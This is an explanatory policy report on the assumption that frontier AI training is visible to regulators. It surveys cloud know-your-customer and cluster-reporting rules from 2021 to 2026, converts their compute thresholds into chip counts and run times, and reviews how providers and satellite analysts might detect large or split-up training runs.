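# The compute-visibility assumption behind cloud know-your-customer rules and cluster reporting

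## What do these rules assume about where AI is trained?

The visibility assumption is that training the most capable AI models requires a few large concentrations of chips, and that regulators can observe them. Two kinds of rules depend on it. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to verify who their customers are. Cluster-reporting rules require the owners of large groups of AI chips to tell a government what they have and where it is. Both are meant to let governments know about advanced models early. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that the US government used to learn of a new advanced model only after its developer had announced it.

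Neither kind of rule helps if training happens somewhere unmonitored. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI through its chips, says that most monitoring and enforcement proposals assume centralised, identifiable data centres, and calls this assumption "increasingly fragile". Some parts of the assumption are more fragile than others.

### How computing power becomes an AI model

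AI chips are high-end processors built for AI work and installed in data centres. Many descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images and AI researchers took up around 2010. Analysts commonly measure AI computing power in "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The research group Epoch AI puts the world's total at around 20 million H100-equivalents.

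An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and is usually abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operation. Rules about clusters generally use the speed of the hardware, in operations per second, while rules about models generally use the total number of operations in a training run. The two measures are easy to confuse. One common regulatory threshold is a total of 10^26 operations. An H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, about 40% of its rated speed, so a single chip would need about 8,000 years to reach that threshold, and 20,000 chips would need just under five months.

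A cluster is a set of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one job. In conventional training, each chip processes its own portion of the data, and then all the chips must combine their results before the next step can begin. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so developers have put them side by side. Sastry and colleagues cite a machine with 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon's cloud business. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, it draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

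Each stage of developing and running a model uses this hardware differently. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous quantity of it. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. The developer then runs the trained model to produce answers, which is called inference.

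Answering one query takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for training, but models answer a great many queries. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload; Google put inference at 60% of its own machine-learning energy use in 2019–2021. These figures are old, but they show why a building full of AI chips is not by itself evidence of a training run. It is also not evidence that a famous developer is using the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

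### Cloud rental and the banking model

A developer can buy chips or rent them. When Sastry and colleagues surveyed the rental market, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated it outside China, and most major developers of large models belonged to or partnered with one of them.

Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they have a record of how much computing each customer has rented. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chip's speed gives the maximum number of operations the customer can have performed. A provider can therefore notice that a customer is nearing a threshold without looking at any code or data. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its proposal on this fact.

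Egan and Heim took the rest of their proposal from banking. US law requires a bank to identify its customers and their "beneficial owners", the people who really own or control a company. The bank must also assess risk, examine riskier customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Under the proposal, a cloud provider would verify the company and its owners, ask what the computing is for, keep records, and report any customer that matches a high-risk profile set by the government. The duty would apply only above a threshold, which they suggested setting at about the computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, so it would have covered a handful of models.

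Reporting rules for banks had mixed results. US regulators did not enforce them from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers split their money into smaller sums, a practice called structuring that Congress eventually made a crime. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to do the same by splitting a large project into pieces that each stay under the compute threshold.

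Cloud providers also have a problem that banks do not face in quite the same way: it can be hard to tell whether a customer is using chips for training or inference, since both can be intensive. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data. Egan and Heim proposed relying on what the provider already knows, namely the type of cluster, how its chips are networked and the hours used. They conceded that customers' statements about their plans would be hard to verify.

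### Why computing power looked like the thing to watch

Developing AI takes data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public. Skill is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government may control the people who have it. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through computing power on the fact that chips, unlike data, algorithms and skill, are physical objects.

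The case for regulating AI through chips first required evidence that chips matter enough. That evidence came from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the inputs used to train it. A model's loss (how badly it predicts the next word) falls roughly as a power of the computing used, so each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about the same proportion. The laws are less reliable for particular skills, which can appear suddenly, but developers still acted on them. The computing used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the computing a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Over two and a half years, the computing used in a leading training run grew about 32-fold, while the computing a dollar buys at least doubled. Developers covered most of the gap by spending more on larger clusters.

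Sastry and colleagues then argued that governments can in fact govern chips, because of four properties:

- Computing power is detectable. A leading cluster in 2024 had tens of thousands of chips, drew as much power as tens of thousands of US households, and stood in a building the size of several football fields that could cost billions of dollars and needed permits.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can shut others out of it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time.
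- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, repeats these properties and puts TSMC's share at approximately 90%. The board was considering a different use, letting rival states check each other's claims about AI, and concluded that the concentration reduces the number of parties that must agree to a verification system. It outlined a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider confirms the notification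 before granting access to the chips.

Although the harm comes from use, Sastry and colleagues argue for watching training because use is too small-scale and scattered to detect. A single copy of a model runs on modest hardware, and thieves can steal a model that its developer never released. Training is the largest-scale stage and involves the fewest actors, so a regulator who misses it may not get another chance to intervene.

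They acknowledged that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way. They also acknowledged that satellite images show a building but not what its computers are doing, and that detection would be harder if developers learned to train across many sites.

Those caveats reveal a gap in the argument, because all four properties are properties of chips, while the rules are meant to detect training runs. A regulator could know how many chips TSMC made last year and who Nvidia sold them to, and still not know that a particular run was under way.

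### Five claims inside one assumption

Getting from countable chips to visible training takes five separate claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. Frontier capability needs very many operations. If better methods reach the same capability with fewer, training slips below the thresholds without anyone hiding anything. There is fresh reason to test this claim. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. "Most" does leave room for the largest models to have used more.

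2. These operations run in few places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that developers had already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre. A company that links three of its own giant sites is still easy to find, however. Thousands of volunteers pooling their chips over the internet would be another matter, and whether training methods that need little communication can keep up with the frontier is an open question.

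3. The places give off signs that outsiders can see. Power demand, cooling equipment, building permits and chip purchases all count. The signs weaken as sites shrink or as owners take trouble to conceal them.

4. An observer can tell training from other work. This is the cloud provider's problem with the anonymous chip-hour, and the satellite analyst has it worse.

5. Whoever sees the training is within a regulator's reach. Egan and Heim could lean on the fact that most cloud providers were in the United States. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warned that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction. A foreign provider may know precisely who its customer is and owe the regulator nothing.

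How much each claim matters depends on the rule. A duty to report clusters can work even if nobody can tell training from inference, because the owner must report the hardware whatever it is used for. A duty to report training runs depends on being able to tell them apart. If a developer uses structuring, such as spreading one run over four cloud companies, each provider sees only an unremarkable customer, even if every site is visible and every provider is within reach of the rules.

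The five claims can also fail together, so they are not independent safeguards. Anything that reduces the number of operations needed for training makes the necessary clusters smaller, and smaller clusters are easier to scatter and harder to spot.

### Planning for an assumption that may fail

Planners have a method for this sort of problem. Around 1990, researchers at RAND, a US research institute, were helping the US Army think about its doctrine up to thirty years ahead, and found that projecting trends worked badly in very uncertain times. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting from what a plan takes for granted. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly were it false; Dewar's 2002 book of the same name calls such an assumption "load-bearing". It is vulnerable if plausible events within the planning period could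 make it false. For vulnerable assumptions, planners define signposts, events or thresholds that show an assumption weakening. They then choose shaping actions, which protect the assumption, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar's example is a dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, booking the table ahead is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case yours breaks down is a hedging action.

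The visibility assumption is load-bearing because KYC checks and cluster reports would miss the most important training if the assumption failed. One signpost of failure would be a frontier-level model from a developer with no known access to a large cluster. Deciding in advance how a government should respond is a separate task. Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be unambiguous and not the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead, a standard that is hard to meet when developers may be hiding their training. A shaping action would be to let cloud providers compare customer records so that they could recognize a training run split among them. Egan and Heim recommended this but noted that US antitrust law might be an obstacle. A hedging action would be to build the means to verify what individual chips are doing. This work would have to start before the signpost appears, because the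 UN Scientific Advisory Board expected sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's hardware.

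## Which rules depend on the assumption, and what do they cover?

Governments have been writing rules that rest on the visibility assumption since 2021, but most were dropped before anyone had to comply. Of the rules traced here, three bind companies today: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, and a US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Only the export rule requires anyone to check who is using a data centre.

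### The federal attempt, 2021 to 2025

In January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump issued the first US rule on cloud customers, an order unrelated to AI that told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, connect the order to the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia got into US government networks partly through Microsoft's cloud services. Industry pushed back, and the effort stalled early in the Biden administration.

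President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, revived the idea for AI and added reporting duties. Developers had to notify the federal government of any training run above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data such as DNA. Anyone who acquired or owned a large cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. The Commerce Department also had to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

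Heim and Egan (2023) backed the 10^26 figure in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment sent to Commerce that December, because it left out every existing model and would catch the next generation. They also wanted the department to monitor activity below the threshold by collecting regional totals from cloud companies every six months. A jump in small jobs from China might indicate structuring. To catch a customer who spreads a run over several providers, they suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. They opposed barring whole countries from large-scale rental because they expected this to push Chinese demand towards less regulated providers.

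Commerce published its cloud proposal in January 2024. It would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, telephone number and internet addresses, and to establish who really owned the account. The requirement would also have applied to resellers, which buy cloud capacity in bulk and rent it out. For a large training run, providers would have had to report the expected amount of computing, the start and finish dates, and facts about the model and the customer's security. If a customer was a malicious hacker, the government could have made the provider close the account.

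Allison and Triolo expected providers to rely on the customer's word for details of the training. They also reported that a group of French experts had warned President Macron that the plan endangered privacy and trade secrets and could entrench American dominance.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at Commerce, made a second proposal. It would have implemented the order's other duties by requiring quarterly reports from developers with runs above 10^26 operations and from owners of clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, before either proposal was final. His 2021 order remained in force, but no final rules had yet implemented it.

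### California and the European Union

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Its full KYC duty would have required operators of clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second to identify any customer who rented enough computing to train such a model, ask what the computing was for, and be able to shut the job down.

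Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. If he was right, a regulator could see every large cluster in the world and still miss dangerous models.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the KYC duty, leaving cloud companies with no role. The count includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Frontier developers must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a safety framework.

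The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025.

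Both laws rely on developers to identify themselves. That works tolerably for OpenAI or Google, which are too prominent to overlook. Neither law requires cloud providers or chip owners to report anything that might expose a developer who failed to do so.

### Export controls reach the cloud

Meanwhile, the US was building a second set of rules from export law. Since October 2022 it had stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still legally rent the same chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, attributes this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore serve a Chinese company with chips that were illegal to ship to China.

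In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to try to govern the chips worldwide. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes the rule as a framework for AI models and large clusters of chips. The rule's reporting provisions used total processing performance (TPP), an export-control measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, some buyers had to certify that they would not pass chips, or cloud access to them, outside a list of 18 approved destinations. For shipments above 253,000,000 TPP, BIS had to receive the certificate before the chips shipped.

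Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the rule's purpose as giving trustworthy buyers access to advanced models and "the large clusters of advanced computing integrated circuits necessary to train them". Much of the visibility assumption depends on such clusters being necessary for training. Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce them.

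### The rule of November 2026

Its replacement is an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the government collects comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, because another executive order prescribes the term.

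The central provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore covered. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS will decide applications case by case.

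The know-your-customer (KYC) requirement is in the opening summary of the rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even indirectly. Banks have to ask the same question about beneficial owners. But this is a licensing rule, so a data centre that finds no such owner has no licence to apply for, and BIS learns little about customers the data centre has wrongly cleared.

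The licence requirement also applies after chips are delivered. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence to start serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that shops and social media companies show their users, are exempt because BIS does not regard them as the same security threat.

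The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with US headquarters are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports. Those reports should give BIS a partial record of where chips go, whereas the 2023 order sought the location of every large cluster.

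Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS will add up computing across sites. Comments close on January 19, 2027, so both could still change.

The rule has one large gap, because its new provision does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The provision requires a licence when hardware moves to or within a foreign country, and BIS describes its target as "overseas data centers". Renting chips in Virginia involves no export of hardware.

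### Thresholds in chips and days

Regulators have set these thresholds in three different units, and converting them shows how far apart they are. TPP is speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. For the 16-bit numbers common in training, 12,000,000 TPP is therefore 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10^17) operations per second. An H100 performs about 989 trillion per second at that bit length, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second and take about 39 days to reach 10^24 operations.

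The same arithmetic gives the other figures below. The power column excludes cooling and uses the figure of 10.2 kilowatts per eight H100s that Sastry and colleagues cite.

| Threshold | H100s | Power | Time for 10^24 | Time for 10^25 | Time for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP (2026 rule) | about 760 | 1 MW | 39 days | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 253,000,000 TPP (Diffusion Rule certificates) | about 16,000 | 20 MW | 1.8 days | 18 days | 183 days |
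| 10^20 operations per second (2023 order) | about 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

The 2023 order's cluster threshold was more than 130 times as high as the one now in force for Chinese customers. It matched the order's threshold for training runs, since a cluster just large enough to report could finish a reportable run in a month. At 130 megawatts, such a cluster would also have been hard to hide. A one-megawatt installation can fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre, where outsiders are unlikely to spot it, so enforcement of the 2026 rule depends almost entirely on what providers know about their customers.

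An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but its TPP stays the same because the bit length halves as the speed doubles. The 2023 order counted operations regardless of bit length, so about 50,000 H100s would have reached its threshold at 8 bits. A developer able to train entirely in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation could also halve all the times in the table.

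A customer willing to wait can stay under a speed threshold and still complete a large training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links but the same arithmetic speed. That cluster has about 32 million TPP, so an overseas data centre renting it to DeepSeek today would need a licence. But the main training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 758 chips, just under the threshold, could complete in five months. Over a full year, a customer at the limit could perform 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just short of the EU's threshold. Reaching 10^26 in 90 days would take about 43 such installations working together.

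### One building or several

Whether those 43 installations would count as one cluster depends on how a rule defines the term. Executive Order 14110 counted machines as a cluster only if they were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected by links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and together capable of 10^20 operations per second. Two sites with 60,000 H100s each would not have met this definition at 16-bit speeds, even if one developer had connected them by cable and trained a single model on both.

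The order's definition for cloud reporting had the same flaw. Until Commerce replaced it, a foreign customer's run counted only if it both exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster of that kind. A run ten times the threshold, split between two buildings, would not have counted. SB 1047 kept the link-speed and capacity criteria but dropped the single-building requirement.

The 2026 rule goes further by adding together the computing in "linked data centers". In Morrison Foerster's paraphrase, these are sites whose network lets them pool resources, spread work among themselves and keep copies of the same data, so that they function "as a unified whole". The definition covers the distributed training that large companies already do. Two halls on one campus, or a cloud company's sites in Johor and Singapore, could well qualify. Low-communication training is designed for weaker connections,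 with separate groups of chips working alone for long stretches and exchanging updates only occasionally. Those sites are training one model, but it is debatable whether they are sharing resources as a unified whole. If the customer rents each site from a different company, neither operator may know that the other is involved.

BIS justifies the threshold by saying that it restricts computing "at a computing power level that can be used for training or running" advanced models. Including "running" means that providers do not have to distinguish training from inference, which they do badly. But the exemption for recommender systems means they still have to distinguish recommenders from other AI models that use the same chips. If a Chinese customer claims to be ranking videos, the provider has to decide whether to believe it, and cannot inspect the workload if the customer uses confidential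 computing.

### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would close the Virginia gap by letting Commerce control remote access as well as the movement of chips. The House-passed text, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious national security risk. The bill sets no computing threshold; Commerce would decide what to regulate and keep Congress informed. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill-tracking page, lists it as referred to the Senate Banking Committee. The committee's chair, Tim Scott, has since endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures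 for Defense Bill* (2026). That endorsement concerned restrictions on selling chips to China, so it does not settle whether Congress will regulate chip rental. A separate proposal, the Chip Security Act, concerns verifying where chips are.

The Cloud Security Act, introduced on June 26, 2026, is more modest. It would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce when they suspect a Chinese military contractor of renting their chips, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Current law keeps providers from handing customers' records to the government, so they may fear that reporting such a suspicion is illegal. One sponsor, John Moolenaar, said the bill would "require" companies to verify their users' identity, which is much stronger than permission to report.

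The FRONTIER Act would bring back federal oversight of American developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) defines a frontier model by the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used in later modifications. Developers would report serious incidents to a new Commerce official, and larger developers, defined by revenue and spending on AI, would also have to register. The bill would block states from imposing new duties of the same kind, and the summary names SB 53 among the laws the bill targets. The bill has been with House committees since its introduction on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

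The summary says the new official could increase the computing threshold but mentions no power to lower it. That would make sense if the main danger were that ordinary models would come to use enough computing to meet the definition, burdening small companies with paperwork. But better training methods reduce the computing a model needs. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below 10^26 operations, so they would fall outside the bill's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still be covered if it had ever trained a larger one, but a newcomer that used efficient methods from the start might never be.

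### What each rule needs to be true

The table's last column uses short names for the five claims in the visibility assumption: "operations" (very many), "places" (few), "signs" (visible to outsiders), "type of work" (training or something else) and "reach" (the regulator's). The entries for developers' own reports assume that developers are honest, and a regulator would need all five claims to be true to catch one who isn't.

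| Rule | Who reports or checks | Unit | Threshold | Status, December 2026 | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 order on cloud customers | Cloud providers | Foreign accounts | None | Survived the 2025 revocation; rules proposed in 2024 | Reach |
| Executive Order 14110, runs | Developers | Total operations | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Revoked January 2025 | Operations, reach |
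| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Cluster owners | Operations per second in one data centre | 10^20 | Revoked January 2025 | Operations, places, signs, reach |
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Cloud providers and resellers | Foreign accounts; total operations | None for identity checks; 10^26 for training reports | Unfinished when the 2023 order fell | Reach for identity checks; also operations, places and type of work for training reports |
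| Commerce proposal, September 2024 | Developers and cluster owners | Total operations; operations per second | 10^26; 10^20 | Unfinished when the 2023 order fell | Operations, places, signs, reach |
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers and cluster operators | Total operations and cost; operations per second | 10^26 and $100 million; 10^20 | Vetoed September 2024 | Operations, places, reach |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers | Total operations | 10^26 | In force | Operations, reach |
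| EU AI Act | Developers | Total operations | 10^25 | In force | Operations, reach |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Exporters and chip buyers | TPP per shipment | 253,000,000 for filing certificates | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 | Operations, places, reach |
| Remote-access rule | Data centres and chip suppliers | TPP, linked sites combined | 12,000,000 | In force since November 19, 2026; open for comment | Operations, places, reach; type of work for the recommender exemption |
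| Remote Access Security Act | Left to Commerce | Remote access | None | Passed the House; referred to Senate committee | Reach |
| Cloud Security Act | Cloud providers, voluntarily | Suspected misuse | None | Introduced June 2026 | Type of work, reach |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers | Total operations; revenue and spending for higher tiers | 10^26 | Introduced July 2026; referred to House committees | Operations, reach |

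## How can anyone tell that a large training run is under way?

Apart from the developer, the cloud company renting out the chips is best placed to notice a large training run. Anyone less directly involved has to infer one from buildings, power supplies and paperwork.

### What a cloud provider already knows

Cloud companies collect a lot of data just to bill customers and keep the machines running. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used published privacy policies and six interviews with providers to work out what that data could reveal.

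| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently |
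| Code, training data and settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

Rental records are the hardest evidence to fake, and they alone give a provider the maximum size of a job. The provider can refine that estimate with readings of power and memory traffic, or with counters built into the chips that record the work they actually do. The result is still an upper limit for any single model, because the customer may have divided the time among several jobs. But few customers rent the tens of thousands of chips needed to reach 10^26 operations within a few months, and a provider could identify them from its invoices.

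Identifying the type of job, known as workload classification, takes more data. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier pretraining run to occupy tens of thousands of linked chips at a fairly constant load. The chips would exchange data with each other in characteristic patterns and have little contact with the internet, whereas a chatbot service sends answers to its users all day.

Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which Weiss and colleagues used records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT supercomputer to distinguish ten types of AI job with 95% accuracy. Results would probably be worse in a commercial cloud, because researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than a provider's customers would use, and the jobs covered only a few kinds and sizes of hardware.

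Even a 5% error rate could be too high. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs in a year, of which ten are reportable training runs. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990. Heim and colleagues would therefore have customers declare what a large job is for, use the classifier to check the declaration, and have staff look into doubtful cases.

Classifiers also go out of date as developers change their hardware and methods. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably recognise large-scale pretraining and inference. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model runs inference when it attempts its training tasks. A customer can also disguise a job by deliberately changing its pattern. This usually wastes computing power, and Heim and colleagues suggest that the waste might be too expensive in a run that costs tens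 of millions of dollars.

### What outsiders can see

AI chips produce so much heat that most modern AI data centres need cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, where satellites can photograph it. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes these buildings from warehouses and factories. When Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and confirmed what they had found by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana.

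Permits and announcements provide some of the details missing from the images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. Grid operators announce large new customers, and companies sometimes disclose their own power capacity or chip numbers. If the chip type is undisclosed, Epoch AI infers it from its records of who owns which chips, assuming that chips go into use about three months after sale.

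Epoch AI estimates a building's power by counting its cooling units and measuring their fans from above. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, which implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed a water flow that converts to almost exactly the same figure.

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, shows how the whole method works. Epoch AI had six sources for its power capacity, which put each building at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Crusoe, the company developing the site, also disclosed that each building has 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports. That makes it possible to check the estimate:

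1. Each chip is rated at about 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the network, which gives 2.09 kilowatts.
2. At that rate, 50,000 chips need about 104 megawatts.
3. Epoch AI's standard allowance for cooling and other overheads at such a site is 40%, which brings the total to 146 megawatts.

The same calculation can also estimate a site's chip count from its power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site's computing equipment at 824 megawatts as of November 2026. Dividing that by 2.09 kilowatts per chip gives about 395,000 chips. Each can do about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the site has the equivalent of roughly a million H100s. Epoch AI's own estimate is 1,019,000.

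Few sites can be checked in so many ways. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Its researchers once mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Sites below 100 megawatts are easier to miss, and some local governments don't put permits online.

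Observers can sometimes tell whether a building is in use. For *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's profile of a site in Inner Mongolia, researchers looked for water vapour, parked cars, and coloured blurs on the cooling fans, which indicate that the fans are moving. They estimated that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation by August 2026.

It is much harder to find out who is using the chips, and for what. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users of a site in Memphis: Anthropic, Cursor and the site's owner, SpaceXAI. For a site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips only as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance".

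A large training run could also start and finish between images. If every chip at Abilene worked on one job at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, the site could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. Epoch AI had seven high-resolution images of Horinger in total. A regulator relying on such images would know that Abilene was capable of a reportable run, but could easily miss the run itself.

### Can providers detect a run that someone has split up?

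Compute structuring, the AI counterpart of splitting up bank transactions, includes disguising a job as well as dividing it among providers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could catch it if they worked together. Their argument rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can support frontier training.
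- These companies can record the size, duration and network traffic of each job without reading the customer's data.
- They verify who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Providers would flag any job that might be training, starting well below the legal threshold. Each customer's flagged jobs would be added up across all providers, and a high enough total or rate of computing would lead to an inspection. Seferis and Fist accept that this would cause false alarms, because they consider an unnecessary inspection much less serious than a missed run. The scheme would still work if developers could avoid detection only by stretching a run over three years or more, because the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

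Seferis and Fist reason from their assumptions and do not test the scheme on real cloud records. They acknowledge that the reporting they assume is only partly in place. Their assumption about the number of providers applies to frontier-scale training, but many more companies can supply the roughly 760 H100s at which the November 2026 export rule starts to apply. Counting a customer's jobs together also requires knowing that they belong to the same customer, and Tan (2026) warns in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that shell companies can hide who owns an account.

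Heim and colleagues were also optimistic because they expected each new generation of models to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were set just above existing models, a developer would have to split the training of the next model among more than ten providers to stay under it at each one, and few providers have enough chips. But this argument holds only if frontier models go well past the threshold, and Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models shows that some never reach it.

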